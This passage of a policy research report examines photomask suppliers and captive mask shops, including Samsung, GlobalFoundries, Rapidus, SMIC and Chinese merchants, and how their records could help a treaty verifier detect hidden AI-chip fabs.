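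Photronics says that most customers also use more than one supplier, and it often has an understanding that it will get a set percentage of a customer's orders. One merchant may therefore not know about a design that went to a rival. A verifier with access to all three companies' order books could assemble a more complete record of orders than any of the companies has.

The three firms make a minority of the world's masks. Captive shops made 64% of masks by value in 2018. If they still do, a group with 80% of the merchant market would make only about 29% of the total. The group's share is probably lower for the most advanced chips, because large chipmakers keep their most difficult masks in-house. A company that already owned a suitable mask shop could make a secret set there, and the merchants would have no record of it.

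Smaller merchants supply part of the rest of the market. Photronics names seven competitors besides DNP and Tekscend, including Taiwan Mask Corporation, Compugraphics, Hoya and two firms in Shenzhen. Taiwan Mask mainly serves older processes, so it is unlikely to supply the critical masks for a current AI chip. But an advanced set also contains coarse masks, and half of the masks in the 65 nm set were neither critical nor nearly critical. Someone who could make the critical masks or obtain them elsewhere might buy the rest from a small merchant, and the merchant would see only an ordinary order for older types of mask.

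Some of the chips made under that plan would fail, because masks from different shops line up less well. A hidden fab's operators might accept that loss if they cared more about secrecy than profit.

The list of small merchants is also likely to change more often than the list of large ones. Tekscend Photomask says the barriers to entry for older masks are low and reports competition from new firms. It keeps its own old machines running with replacement parts because nobody sells the same models new. A verifier would have to follow a larger, less stable group of companies, many using decades-old equipment, to monitor the part of the market that matters least for AI chips.

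Intermediaries are a more serious problem. A design company may order the masks for a chip that another company will print. When IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries shared a chipmaking technology, Toppan advertised its masks as ready for any design company that used one of their fabs. The delivery address could still identify the fab in that case, but a broker or trading company could order a set, take delivery in one country and forward it to another. The seller's records would then show only the first delivery address, not the fab's.

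Hiding a fab behind a broker is harder with advanced masks, because the merchant and the fab have to compare test results until the masks print correctly. A broker could pass those results along without naming the fab, but somebody would still have to explain which process they came from. An engineer at the merchant would have good reason to wonder why a trading company wanted masks that matched no known fab. Older masks have looser tolerances, so a broker could give a much less detailed explanation.

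A government could also put pressure on merchants that have plants in its territory. In China, Photronics began production in Hefei and Xiamen in 2019, DNP has a stake in the Xiamen plant, and Tekscend has a plant in Shanghai. If China were under suspicion, it could require these plants to fill an order and keep it secret. Photronics warns investors that China might even expropriate its plants there. If the United States were under suspicion, the same concern would apply to the three plants Photronics has there and the one Tekscend has.

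Foreign ownership makes secret orders somewhat easier to detect. A plant in Shanghai that shares a scheduling system with plants in Taoyuan and Asaka cannot easily take on 90 extra masks without somebody at headquarters noticing the lost machine time. To hide the job, the local managers would have to log it as something else, such as maintenance or process tests. Managers at a plant with only domestic owners would not have to hide it from a headquarters abroad.

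The foreign merchants may also see less of China's chip industry in the future. Tekscend Photomask reports stronger competition from Chinese mask makers, which it attributes to the separation of the American and Chinese economies and China's policy of buying domestic products, and it plans to invest selectively in China. Export controls that stop merchants from serving a company have a similar effect, because the company then orders from suppliers whose records a foreign verifier is less likely to see.

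A merchant mask shop is therefore most useful as a source of warning when a fab needs advanced masks, has no mask shop of its own, and would have to buy from a supplier under another government's jurisdiction.

### The Pentagon's trusted mask makers

The US Department of Defense (DoD) already inspects mask makers to guard against someone altering or copying the chips in its weapons during production. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies at each step of the supply chain. Companies can apply as designers, mask makers, foundries, packagers or testers, according to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*. DoD rules require military programs to buy from an accredited supplier when a chip is designed or made specifically for them.

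DMEA assesses the integrity of a company's people and processes. An accredited supplier must keep an assured chain of custody, meaning a record of who held the product at each stage. It must also prevent tampering, protect the chip from reverse engineering, and pose no reasonable threat of interrupting supply. In slides for a defense industry conference, Chesebrough (2024) listed processes, integrity, quality and data as the basis for judging a supplier, with known criteria for the whole supply chain.

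DMEA also accredits brokers and aggregators, which stand between the buyer and the manufacturer. This supports the worry that intermediaries are common in the chip trade, but it also suggests that a treaty could require brokers who handle masks to register and keep the same custody records as mask shops.

As of October 2017, the only accredited sites that could make masks under the scheme were Photronics' plant in Allen, Texas, and a GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont. Photronics' membership shows that a large merchant will let a government examine how it handles designs and masks while it continues to serve commercial customers. Photronics agreed to this even though it describes its revenue from US government contracts as insignificant.

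A June 2025 instruction (DoD, 2025) lets military programs obtain trusted chips through long-term contracts that DMEA arranges, as well as from accredited suppliers. It also requires DMEA to set criteria for judging chips on evidence. Presumably some makers of the most advanced chips see too little military business to justify becoming accredited. A treaty could not make participation voluntary in this way, because the mask shops that stayed out would be the obvious places to send a secret order.

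The scheme also covers less of a mask shop's work than a treaty would have to. Many accredited suppliers also sell an ordinary commercial service, and buyers have to ask explicitly for the trusted one. The Pentagon, the supplier and the inspectors all want the same job to go well, and none of them needs to check what the shop makes for anyone else. A treaty inspector would be looking for a job that the customer wanted to hide, and so would need to be able to check all of the shop's work, including orders from customers who had never agreed to an inspection.

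## Samsung, GlobalFoundries and Rapidus: chipmakers that buy some or all of their masks

Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, makes most of its own masks but has recently begun to buy the easier ones. GlobalFoundries, a foundry with fabs on three continents, gets masks from a shop in Dresden that it half owns. Rapidus, a Japanese company preparing to open a leading-edge fab, appears to have no mask shop. A verifier would want to know which of these companies' masks pass from one firm to another, and so leave two sets of records, and whether those masks could help identify an AI chip.

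### Samsung sends out its easier masks

Until 2025 Samsung made all its masks itself to keep its technology from leaking, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsourcing Low-End Photomasks, Focusing Resources on ArF and EUV* (2025), which summarizes a report in the Korean trade publication The Elec. That May, Samsung was evaluating two outside suppliers, Tekscend and Photronics's South Korean subsidiary, PKL. Samsung placed an order with PKL in September, and Tekscend expected to receive one soon, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Photomasks for the First Time* (2025). The Elec relied on unnamed industry sources for both reports.

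The order covered i-line and KrF masks for memory chips. These names refer to the light that prints the pattern, which has a wavelength of 365 nm for i-line, 248 nm for KrF, 193 nm for ArF and 13.5 nm for EUV. Shorter wavelengths print finer detail, so i-line and KrF masks carry a chip's coarser layers. Samsung kept the ArF and EUV masks for itself.

Samsung could reportedly still make the masks it sent out for less than it cost to buy them. It outsourced them to free resources for ArF and EUV work. DRAM, the memory that holds the data a processor is working on, once needed 30 to 40 masks per design and now needs more than 60, so each new product takes much more of a mask shop's time. When a shop is full, making a coarse mask delays a more valuable one. An old mask writer can't draw an EUV mask, but the shop can retrain the engineers who ran it and put a newer machine in its place.

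Other memory makers seem to be doing the same. *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* (Wang, 2026) reported in November that memory makers were keeping their EUV masks in-house but outsourcing more of their conventional ones, although they had long worried about losing intellectual property. The claim comes from Tekscend, a merchant that gains from the trend, but it matches what The Elec reported about Samsung a year earlier.

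It is less clear whether Tekscend got its order from Samsung. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the South Korean city of Icheon to build a third plant there, but Tekscend Photomask (2026) did not name the customers the plant would serve. SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival in memory, is based in Icheon, so the plant could be for either company or both. Samsung could also be the unnamed customer behind the brief jump in Tekscend's memory masks in early 2026, but so could any other large memory maker.

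### What the outsourced masks would reveal

Leading AI processors work alongside stacks of DRAM chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a verifier of an AI treaty might want to know about Samsung's memory production as well as its processors. The masks at PKL would be a poor place to start. Samsung reportedly chose them because a leak would do it little harm, and an inspector is unlikely to learn much more from them than a rival could. Samsung still makes its own masks for the layers that show how advanced a memory chip is.

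HBM may be a partial exception. The chips in a stack pass signals through vertical holes several micrometers wide, which ordinary memory chips usually lack. I-line light can easily print holes of that size. If Samsung outsourced the mask for the holes, the merchant would have a fairly clear sign that the chip was meant for stacking, though some server memory is stacked too. Samsung does not appear to have said which layers it outsources.

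An order for coarse masks is also evidence that the finer masks for the same chip exist, or soon will. Suppose PKL delivers 20 masks for a design that needs 60. An inspector could ask Samsung to account for the other 40 in its own logs and explain any that are missing. This gives the inspector an outside check on a captive shop's records, which was not available when Samsung made all its own masks. But the check works only for designs that Samsung chooses to send out. A machine that can write ArF masks can also write coarse ones, so a company with a secret product would make the whole set itself.

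The Elec's reports cover only memory chips. Samsung is also a foundry and began producing 2 nm chips in 2025, but the reports give no evidence that it buys masks for the processors it makes for customers. A merchant mask shop would probably have no record of an AI processor made at Samsung, but the company that designed the processor would still have the design file, as TSMC's customers do. As with Intel, there is no outside customer to ask about Samsung's own memory chips.

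Samsung buys blanks even for the masks it makes in-house. Fewer of these purchases may cross a border in future. Tsai and Kuo reported in *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process* that Samsung planned to start using Korean blanks for EUV as early as the second quarter of 2026, to reduce its reliance on Japan. It was also looking for Korean replacements for its Japanese ArF blanks and EUV pellicles, according to TrendForce. A Korean supplier would keep records just as a Japanese one does, but the same government would have authority over both the supplier and the mask shop, and customs would have no record of the delivery.

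The number of masks Samsung makes in-house will probably grow. Samsung plans to use High NA EUV machines for future DRAM, which it and ASML describe as an industry first. Moving a layer from ArF to EUV may reduce the total number of masks, but EUV masks are the type memory makers are least willing to outsource.

South Korea's independent mask makers were running at more than 90% of capacity when Samsung placed its order. The Elec expected the order to make it harder for rival foundries to get masks. Secret orders are slightly harder to place with a busy mask maker, because 60 extra masks would delay another customer's order. Some of the demand came from Chinese chip design companies without fabs, so some South Korean mask makers have pattern data for chips designed in China.

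### GlobalFoundries and its half-owned shop in Dresden

The Advanced Mask Technology Center (AMTC) in Dresden has been a joint venture since it opened in 2002, founded by two chipmakers, AMD and Infineon, and one merchant, DuPont Photomasks. It initially supported AMD's processor production in the city. DuPont's business became Toppan Photomasks in 2005, and in 2009 Toppan and GlobalFoundries became the partners, with equal shares (GlobalFoundries (2018)). Toppan's mask business has since become Tekscend. Silicon Saxony's *Advanced Mask Technology Center GmbH & Co.KG*, the regional industry association's entry for the shop, still lists GlobalFoundries and Toppan as the partners.

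Joint ownership lets a chipmaker have a stake in a mask shop without having to keep it busy alone. By 2018 the owners had put more than $600 million into the shop, including over €100 million in 2017. GlobalFoundries would have struggled to keep that much equipment busy by itself, but its partner, a merchant mask maker, brings in orders from other chipmakers. The arrangement gives GlobalFoundries a shop near its Dresden fab with a strong reason to put GlobalFoundries' work first, and it gives the merchant a large, dependable customer.

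AMTC supplies GlobalFoundries' fabs in Dresden, Singapore, and Malta, New York, and also makes masks for customers of its merchant partner, Tekscend, around the world. The same mask-writing machine could therefore make masks for a part-owner's fab and for an unrelated company on the same day. An inspector who had only Tekscend's list of plants would think AMTC was a merchant shop, while GlobalFoundries' engineers might reasonably regard it as their own.

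AMTC is a separate legal entity from GlobalFoundries and keeps its own accounts, so the inspector could compare AMTC's mask deliveries with what GlobalFoundries' fabs received. But GlobalFoundries owns half of AMTC, so their records are less independent than those of a merchant mask shop and an ordinary customer.

AMTC's other owner, Tekscend, partly makes up for this. If GlobalFoundries wanted AMTC to make a secret mask set, the shop's managers would have to hide the machine time from Tekscend, which owns half of the machines, or persuade it to help. A fully captive shop has no such partner. Photronics and DNP's venture in Xiamen also has two owners, but both are merchant mask makers, so neither is checking on the company that will print the chips.

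Tekscend may know much more about how busy AMTC is than about what it makes. Some of Tekscend's customers compete with GlobalFoundries and would be unlikely to send their patterns to Dresden unless AMTC kept them from GlobalFoundries. AMTC presumably keeps GlobalFoundries' designs from Tekscend in a similar way. If so, a co-owner could confirm the number of masks and hours of machine time, but perhaps not whether a particular mask was for an AI chip.

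A verifier would in any case learn little about current AI production from most of the masks made for GlobalFoundries. Silicon Saxony's entry describes masks for processes from 250 nm to 12 nm, and leading AI processors use much finer ones. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, was made on a 12 nm process, so these masks would matter more if the treaty covered older designs. GlobalFoundries does not use EUV in production, so any EUV masks that the Dresden shop makes for volume production will go to another company's fab. The masks there that are most useful to a verifier will probably belong to Tekscend's customers.

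### What became of the Vermont shop

GlobalFoundries also had its own mask shop at its fab near Burlington, Vermont. In about 2013, Chappell listed it with Samsung, Intel and TSMC among the few companies that used enough masks to justify a captive shop. In August 2019, GlobalFoundries agreed to start buying from Toppan the masks it had been making at Burlington, and Toppan agreed to buy some of the shop's equipment (Toppan Photomasks (2019)). The companies planned to move the tools over several months to Toppan's plants, including the one in Round Rock, Texas, with some of the more advanced tools going to AMTC.

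GlobalFoundries wanted the floor space for making wafers. Neither company called this a closure, but the mask shop must have had little left to do, because the equipment was leaving and Toppan was supplying the masks.

The change would have helped a verifier, although the Vermont fab kept making chips as before. Its masks had previously moved from one part of a GlobalFoundries site to another. After the agreement, the fab bought its masks from another company, with an order and an invoice for each set. If any came from Dresden, American customs also had a record of them.

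It would also have put a verifier's own records out of date. In October 2017, Burlington was one of only two sites with Pentagon accreditation to make masks, but less than two years later its owner was giving up mask making. An inspector using the old list could have visited a building that no longer made masks while its former mask writers were running elsewhere. A register of mask shops would need to track the machines as well as the addresses.

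Chappell mentions two other partnerships between merchants and chipmakers from that period. Photronics worked with the American memory maker Micron, and Toppan worked with IBM. The partnerships spread the cost of developing advanced masks and gave the chipmaker a backup for its critical ones. Franklin Kalk, then Toppan's chief technology officer, called having this backup the "earthquake strategy."

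These backup arrangements matter more to an inspector than their share of production would imply. A merchant can take over critical masks at a few days' notice only if it has already developed a suitable process and the chipmaker has approved its machines. A backup supplier would therefore know roughly how advanced the chipmaker's work was, even in a year when it sold the chipmaker hardly any masks. An inspector could find a useful outside witness by asking a captive shop who its backup supplier is.

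### Who will supply Rapidus?

Rapidus, founded in August 2022, is the best available test of whether a new leading-edge fab has to build its own mask shop. It plans to begin mass production of 2 nm processors in Chitose, Hokkaido, between October 2027 and March 2028. Rapidus has never manufactured chips commercially, but the Japanese government has approved $15 billion in research and development support for it, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026).

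Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that by July 2026 Rapidus had run wafers through an EUV machine and made a 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to large volumes. In April 2026, Japan's industry ministry (METI) said in *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and was at the stage of rough price estimates with about ten of them.

Its main mask supplier will apparently be DNP. In March 2024 DNP became a subcontractor to Rapidus in a government-funded research project and began full-scale development of masks for 2 nm chips (DNP (2024)). The schedule it announced runs closely alongside that of the fab:

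| Japanese fiscal year (from April) | DNP's plan for 2 nm EUV masks |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Start using its second and third multi-beam writers |
| 2025 | Finish developing the manufacturing process |
| 2026 | Begin preparing for production |
| 2027 | Begin mass production, in the same year as Rapidus |

DNP's announcement does not describe a contract to supply production masks, but Chiang and Hsiao report in *DNP to supply photomasks to Rapidus for 2nm chips in 2027* that DNP will supply Rapidus once mass production begins. DNP also invested in Rapidus in February 2026 and linked the investment to its own plans to mass-produce EUV masks (DNP (2026)). A development subcontract and a shareholding are therefore on record. The price and quantity of any production masks, and whether DNP will be the only supplier, do not appear to be public.

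Tekscend's connection to Rapidus is less direct. When it was still called Toppan Photomask, it agreed to develop 2 nm EUV masks, and High NA masks for 1 nm processes, with IBM, whose technology is the basis of Rapidus's process. eeNews Europe's *IBM teams for 2nm, 1nm EUV mask development* describes this work as key for the Rapidus fab. Tekscend's chief executive told Mynavi News that Japan's effort to secure chips at home, including 2 nm chips, was very favorable for the company, but he did not mention Rapidus. Tekscend would be an obvious second supplier and may have provided some of the masks for the prototype, but no contract between it and Rapidus appears to be public.

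Rapidus does not appear to have announced its own mask shop. In April 2026 it opened a chip analysis and testing laboratory next to its fab, and a research center for advanced packaging at a nearby Seiko Epson plant (Rapidus (2026)). Japan's industry minister attended the ceremony, and a company that publicizes a laboratory this way would probably have mentioned a leading-edge mask shop if it were building one. Rapidus could still add one later, and DNP's promise to provide it with mask "technology" may cover more than finished plates.

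### Why Rapidus could manage without a mask shop

Lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason Rapidus buys masks rather than making them. DNP planned to spend ¥50 billion, or about $330 million, to bring its second and third multi-beam writers into use. That is around 2% of the support the Japanese government has approved for Rapidus. A complete shop would cost more because it also needs inspection, repair and cleaning equipment, but even three times DNP's figure would be less than 7% of that support.

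Experience is probably harder to get. DNP had been making masks for decades when it installed its first multi-beam writer in 2016, at a time when no other merchant had one, and it finished its process for 3 nm EUV masks in 2023. Rapidus gave itself about five years from its founding to reach mass production, and it had to learn to run a fab in that time. Learning to make EUV masks as well would have been a second difficult project, and any delay in the masks would have delayed the chips.

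A single new fab would also have trouble keeping a mask shop busy, at least until it had customers. DNP can sell its EUV masks to other chipmakers if Rapidus orders fewer than expected. Buying from outside has a drawback that Rapidus evidently accepts. It promises its customers short production times but will have to wait for another company to deliver the masks.

So a new fab can reach the prototype stage at 2 nm without its own mask shop, as far as anyone has disclosed. It will not be clear before 2028 whether such a fab can also be profitable. For a verifier, it matters more that Rapidus had a lot of help from its mask supplier, DNP. DNP announced its 2 nm program about three and a half years before the fab was due to start mass production, bought two very expensive machines and said publicly what they were for. A fab that had to stay secret could not count on that kind of help.

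Rapidus will buy masks from other companies, including the finest EUV masks, which would best reveal an AI processor. In this respect Rapidus would be easier to verify than Samsung, though Samsung is far larger and also buys masks.

The records would not be very independent, however. DNP owns part of its customer, Rapidus, and the same government has authority over both companies and has invested billions of dollars in the fab. If DNP makes the masks in Japan, which seems likely, they will not pass through customs. A verifier worried about a Japanese violation could compare the two companies' records, but one ministry might be able to influence both.

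Rapidus's customers are a better source of outside evidence, because it will make chips that other companies design. In October 2026 it announced 17 partners to help those customers, including the American design software company Synopsys and the Indian firm Infosys. An AI chip from a foreign customer would leave a copy of the design outside Japan, while one designed secretly by a Japanese agency would not.

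### The label belongs to the mask

AMTC is both captive and merchant, so even a single shop can be hard to label. The terms are accurate only when applied to an individual mask, based on who made it and for whom.

| Mask | Maker | Who else would have a record | Would it help to identify AI chip production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse layer of a Samsung memory chip | PKL, for some products | Samsung and its carrier | Seldom, unless it shows the holes used in stacked memory |
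| EUV layer of the same chip | Samsung | The blank supplier, but without the pattern | Yes, for advanced memory |
| EUV layer of a processor that Samsung prints for a customer | Samsung | The customer | Yes |
| Layer of a chip for GlobalFoundries' Singapore fab | AMTC | GlobalFoundries, Tekscend as co-owner, and customs | Only for older AI chips |
| EUV layer for another Tekscend customer | AMTC, if the order goes to Dresden | Tekscend and the customer | Yes, if the mask is for a large processor |
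| EUV layer of a Rapidus processor | DNP, according to press reports | Rapidus and its customer | Yes |

For Samsung's memory chips, some masks in a set may come from PKL while the rest are made and used inside Samsung. Chipmakers that buy all their masks normally order a whole set from one vendor. A company with its own mask shop can split a set more easily because coarse layers tolerate larger errors, and it naturally makes the difficult layers itself.

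The share of masks that a chipmaker buys could therefore mislead a verifier. Samsung could buy 20 of the 60 masks for every memory chip and truthfully report that outsiders made a third of them, yet no outsider would have seen an EUV pattern. Rapidus would report 100%, and its supplier would have every pattern, including the EUV ones. Even if Samsung bought a much larger share, that would not help a verifier if the company still made in-house the masks that an inspector most needed to see.

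The useful record lists every mask for each chip design, with its layer, type of light, mask shop and receiving fab. Chipmakers must already have most of this information, but the list would need regular updates because mask suppliers can change. Samsung went from making all its masks to buying some within a few months, and GlobalFoundries stopped making masks in Vermont while the fab there kept operating.

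## SMIC and mask making in China

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai-based foundry, makes masks in its own shop and manufactures AI chips for Huawei. China also has Chinese-owned merchant mask makers, and Photronics and Tekscend own plants there. A Chinese chipmaker might therefore be able to get every mask for an advanced chip within China. The same is true of chipmakers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but export controls on mask tools and materials have given Chinese firms an extra reason to invest at home.

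### What SMIC says about its mask shop

In its results for 2018, SMIC announced that it had developed mainland China's first 14 nm masks and could offer them to customers in 2019. SMIC's *招股意向书* (2020), the prospectus for its share listing in Shanghai, states that the masks were by then in stable mass production. According to the prospectus, the mask shop could serve every process that SMIC offered, from 0.35 micrometers down to 14 nm, and also made masks for research on finer ones. SMIC claimed to have the largest and most advanced mask-making facilities in mainland China.

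SMIC also claimed to be the only company in China that could mass-produce masks for FinFET chips. These chips have transistors with a raised fin, and foundries introduced them at about 14 nm. If the claim was correct, no Chinese merchant could have supplied the most difficult masks for an advanced chip in 2020.

SMIC said its own engineers had developed the main steps of its mask process, from data preparation and electron-beam writing to defect inspection. The claim is about methods, so the machines could still be foreign. Labmate Online's *Carl Zeiss gains ground in China* (2013) reported that SMIC had ordered several systems from the German optics company Carl Zeiss for checking, repairing and measuring masks. One of them, called AIMS, imitates the optics of a scanner so that engineers can see, without using a wafer, how a mask will print.

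The prospectus describes the mask shop but doesn't give its address. Its table of SMIC's main buildings lists sites in Shanghai, Beijing and Tianjin, but describes them only as industrial or non-residential premises, factories and a warehouse. The Shanghai site, with about 200,000 square meters of floor space, is a plausible location. Intel's quality certificate gives the building number of Intel's mask shop in Santa Clara. Unless SMIC or the Chinese government declared the location of SMIC's shop, a verifier would have to find it some other way.

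SMIC published its prospectus in 2020, before the United States added it later that year to the Entity List, a register of organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Its recent reports are less specific about advanced work than the prospectus. SMIC's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), has a list of current research projects that starts at 28 nm and does not mention 7 nm. The report's discussion of the industry covers masks only in general terms.

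SMIC's accounts and prospectus also give too little detail for an outsider to estimate how many masks its shop made. SMIC earned about 38.0 billion yuan from its main business in the first half of 2026, of which 35.9 billion came from wafers. The remaining 2.2 billion yuan, roughly $300 million, presumably includes any masks it billed separately, but it also includes other services, so it is only an upper limit on those mask sales. The prospectus names seven kinds of material that made up 94.4% of SMIC's spending on materials in 2019, and mask blanks are not among them. If SMIC counted blanks as materials, it spent at most about 280 million yuan on them that year.

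SMIC's customers are also a weaker source of outside evidence than TSMC's. Chinese customers provided 89.6% of SMIC's main revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 84.2% a year earlier, so for most of its designs the customer's copy of the file is probably also in China, under the same government as the mask shop.

### Why DUV needs more masks

SMIC has no EUV machines, because the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. It prints its finest layers with immersion DUV, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The limit on what one exposure can print follows from a standard formula:

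smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. The factor *k*₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its limit is a half-pitch of about 36 nm. The tightest wires on a typical 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of around 20 nm ("7 nm" is a generation name, not a measurement of any part of the chip), so no DUV machine can print them in one exposure.

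The chipmaker can instead put every other line on a second mask. Each mask then has a half-pitch of about 40 nm, which DUV can print, and the two exposures together give the full pattern. In another method, the chipmaker prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines. Making these lines takes only one mask, but they run unbroken across the chip, so the chipmaker needs more masks to cut them in the right places.

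Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that a modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. With DUV, about a dozen critical layers need two, three or four exposures each where EUV would need one. If every extra exposure uses its own mask, the design needs 12 to 36 more masks than with EUV. The number depends on how the chipmaker divides each layer. Tom's Hardware also linked SMIC's second 7 nm process to higher mask demand for this reason.

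The extra DUV masks are each easier to make than the EUV masks they replace, because they carry coarser patterns, use ordinary transparent blanks, and can be written without the newest multi-beam machines. But they have to match one another very closely. When two masks share a layer, any error in the position of one pattern changes the gap between neighboring lines, which can ruin the chip, so it is safer to write both masks in the same shop, preferably on the same machine.

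An inspector with access to the patterns could recognize this kind of mask set. Software could overlay the masks for one layer and check whether the combined lines are too close together for a single DUV exposure. If they are, the chip is for an advanced DUV process, whatever process is listed on the order form. Regular lines with several cutting masks would be a similar clue.

### Which masks has SMIC demonstrably produced?

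A mask shop can announce a new process, make a few samples, get a fab's approval and then produce masks in volume, but company statements often don't make clear which stage the shop has reached. Finished chips are better evidence than these statements, because a fab can't print chips without a complete mask set.

| Type of mask | Public evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | SMIC said in 2020 that mass production was stable, and it was already selling 14 nm chips | SMIC made these masks in volume, by its own account |
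| 7 nm, with DUV | SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022, according to Fedasiuk and Torres | Complete sets exist, but SMIC has not said who made each mask |
| The next process, with DUV | Wafers for a Huawei AI chip, and reports of 5 nm development | At least some sets exist, but the scale of production is unclear |
| EUV | SMIC's prospectus discusses them as an industry trend | No evidence that SMIC makes them for production, and it has no EUV machine that could use them |

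SMIC probably made the critical 7 nm masks itself. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. SMIC was already making masks for research beyond 14 nm in 2020, and its first 7 nm chips went on sale in 2022. It said that no other mainland company could mass-produce FinFET masks, and a foreign merchant would have had legal reasons to refuse the order once SMIC was on the Entity List. The coarser masks could have come from elsewhere.

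Sources disagree about how much SMIC prints with these masks. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main computing chip in Huawei's AI processors, on its 7 nm process and a successor they describe as about 6 nm. Fedasiuk and Torres describe the process after 7 nm as 5 nm and still in development. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says in a report that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume.

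These sources may disagree partly because they define volume differently. The disagreement matters less for masks than for chips, because even a short production run needs a complete mask set. The committee's low estimate is therefore consistent with a mask shop that can make complete 7 nm sets.

Process names add to the confusion. Patel and colleagues describe how the Chinese memory maker CXMT renamed a process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm, while a new measurement method in the American rules put the same process outside the controls. A treaty that classified masks by process name would be open to similar relabeling. Classifying them by the size and spacing of their features would be safer, because an inspector can measure those on the plate.

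### Merchants with Chinese owners

Qingyi, Longtu and Newway are the best-known Chinese merchant mask makers. Qingyi is a Shenzhen company founded in 1997, and its shares have traded in Shanghai since November 2019, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The exchange's profile describes Qingyi's technology as leading among domestic competitors but doesn't name a process. Qingyi and Newway also make masks for flat-panel displays. These masks are much larger than chip masks and have coarser patterns, so the size of either company is a poor guide to its ability to make masks for chips.

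None of the three companies appears to sell the critical masks for a 7 nm chip. Their established work for chipmakers is on much older processes, and plans for finer masks are not evidence of production. To establish the most advanced mask each company sells today, a verifier would want to see repeat orders from a fab that uses the masks in production. A new building or an electron-beam writer would show only what the company might be able to make after developing a process and getting a customer to approve it.

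Pan Jian (2025), in *光掩模*, a report for the Chinese brokerage TF Securities, found that Japanese, South Korean and other foreign companies held most of the merchant photomask market and mainland Chinese companies only a small share. Pan also counts masks for displays, touch screens and circuit boards, so the finding does not measure China's position in advanced chip masks. It also concerns merchants, whereas SMIC makes masks mostly for its own fabs.

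A merchant shop limited to older generations could still make some of the coarse masks for an advanced chip. If SMIC's own mask shop were full, SMIC could outsource those masks and make the critical ones itself, as Samsung reportedly does with memory chips.

The number of companies that need advanced masks may also be growing. The House committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics, another Chinese foundry, is preparing a 7 nm line at its fab in Shanghai. The line's mask supplier does not appear to be public. Huali could build up its own shop, buy from a Chinese merchant that has advanced faster than its public record suggests, or order from SMIC, a competitor. In the last two cases, Huali and its supplier would both have records of the order, but both firms would be Chinese.

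### Foreign-owned plants in China

Photronics has a plant in Hefei and, jointly with DNP, one in Xiamen. Tekscend has one in Shanghai. Chinese customers have at times wanted more masks than the foreign merchants could make. In 2023, Tom's Hardware summarized a report by The Elec that Toppan (now Tekscend), Photronics and DNP were running at full capacity to meet Chinese demand and that customers were paying extra for rushed orders. The report counted 3,243 Chinese chip design companies without fabs.

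Foreign merchant mask shops have many Chinese customers, so they are a useful source on ordinary Chinese chip design, but they are probably a much poorer source on the chips that an AI treaty would cover. SMIC and Huawei are both under American restrictions, so an American company such as Photronics can't treat either as a normal customer. These restrictions have reduced the chance that a foreign shop will have records of a Chinese AI chip.

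The foreign-owned plants in China also operate under Chinese law. A Chinese customer that buys masks from Tekscend's plant in Taiwan, rather than the one in Shanghai, is using a supplier outside Beijing's control. An inspector should not treat the two plants' records as equally independent just because Tekscend owns both.

### Two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge

Patel and colleagues report that two of SMIC's fabs are connected by a wafer bridge, an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. They argue that the two clean rooms are effectively one fab for production purposes. American rules treated them as separate. One building was on the Entity List and made advanced logic, while the other could import many foreign tools because it was supposed to run only older processes.

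With this layout, a wafer could leave the restricted building, be processed on a newer machine next door, and return. Patel and colleagues ask whether anyone believes the buildings share nothing, but they do not document any wafer making the trip. The bridge is good evidence that SMIC can use both buildings to process the same wafer, but weaker evidence of how often it does so.

Patel and colleagues describe similar neighbors that are not connected by a bridge. In one case, Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the Entity List, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker that was on the list. They say both belong to a network of firms that Huawei controls. They also point out that a buyer can have a tool delivered to a warehouse and move it to a different fab later. They conclude that regulators should treat fabs in China as interchangeable and assume they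 can't control how a tool is used once it arrives.

The same problem would arise with masks, which fabs also commonly move on automated tracks in sealed containers. If a treaty body registered the two SMIC buildings separately, one for AI chips and one for car electronics, a mask could be delivered to the car electronics building and used in the AI chip building. An inspector who checked the delivery address would find nothing wrong.

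A chipmaker could also split the printing between two buildings. Of the 90 masks for an AI chip, it might keep 60 in the building where it had declared the chip and 30 next door. The incomplete set in either building would be a clue for the inspector, because a fab that appears to make finished chips with 60 of the 90 masks must be getting the other layers printed somewhere else.

A treaty would do better to define a fab by how wafers and masks move than by its address or the company named on the license. Buildings connected by a track would count as one facility, and inspectors would examine their masks, tools and wafers together. Nearby buildings without a track are a harder case, since trucks or carts can also carry masks and wafers between them, though more slowly. The treaty could require these buildings to record every mask and unfinished wafer that enters or leaves, and inspectors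 could check the records at each building.

### How a hidden fab could avoid foreign sellers

If a state with domestic merchants and a captive shop like SMIC's secretly builds a fab for AI chips, a domestic design team can send the file to the captive shop, which writes the critical masks. The shop makes the coarse masks itself or orders them from a nearby merchant, and a van takes the whole set to the fab. No foreign mask maker receives the pattern or the delivery address, and the masks never go through customs.

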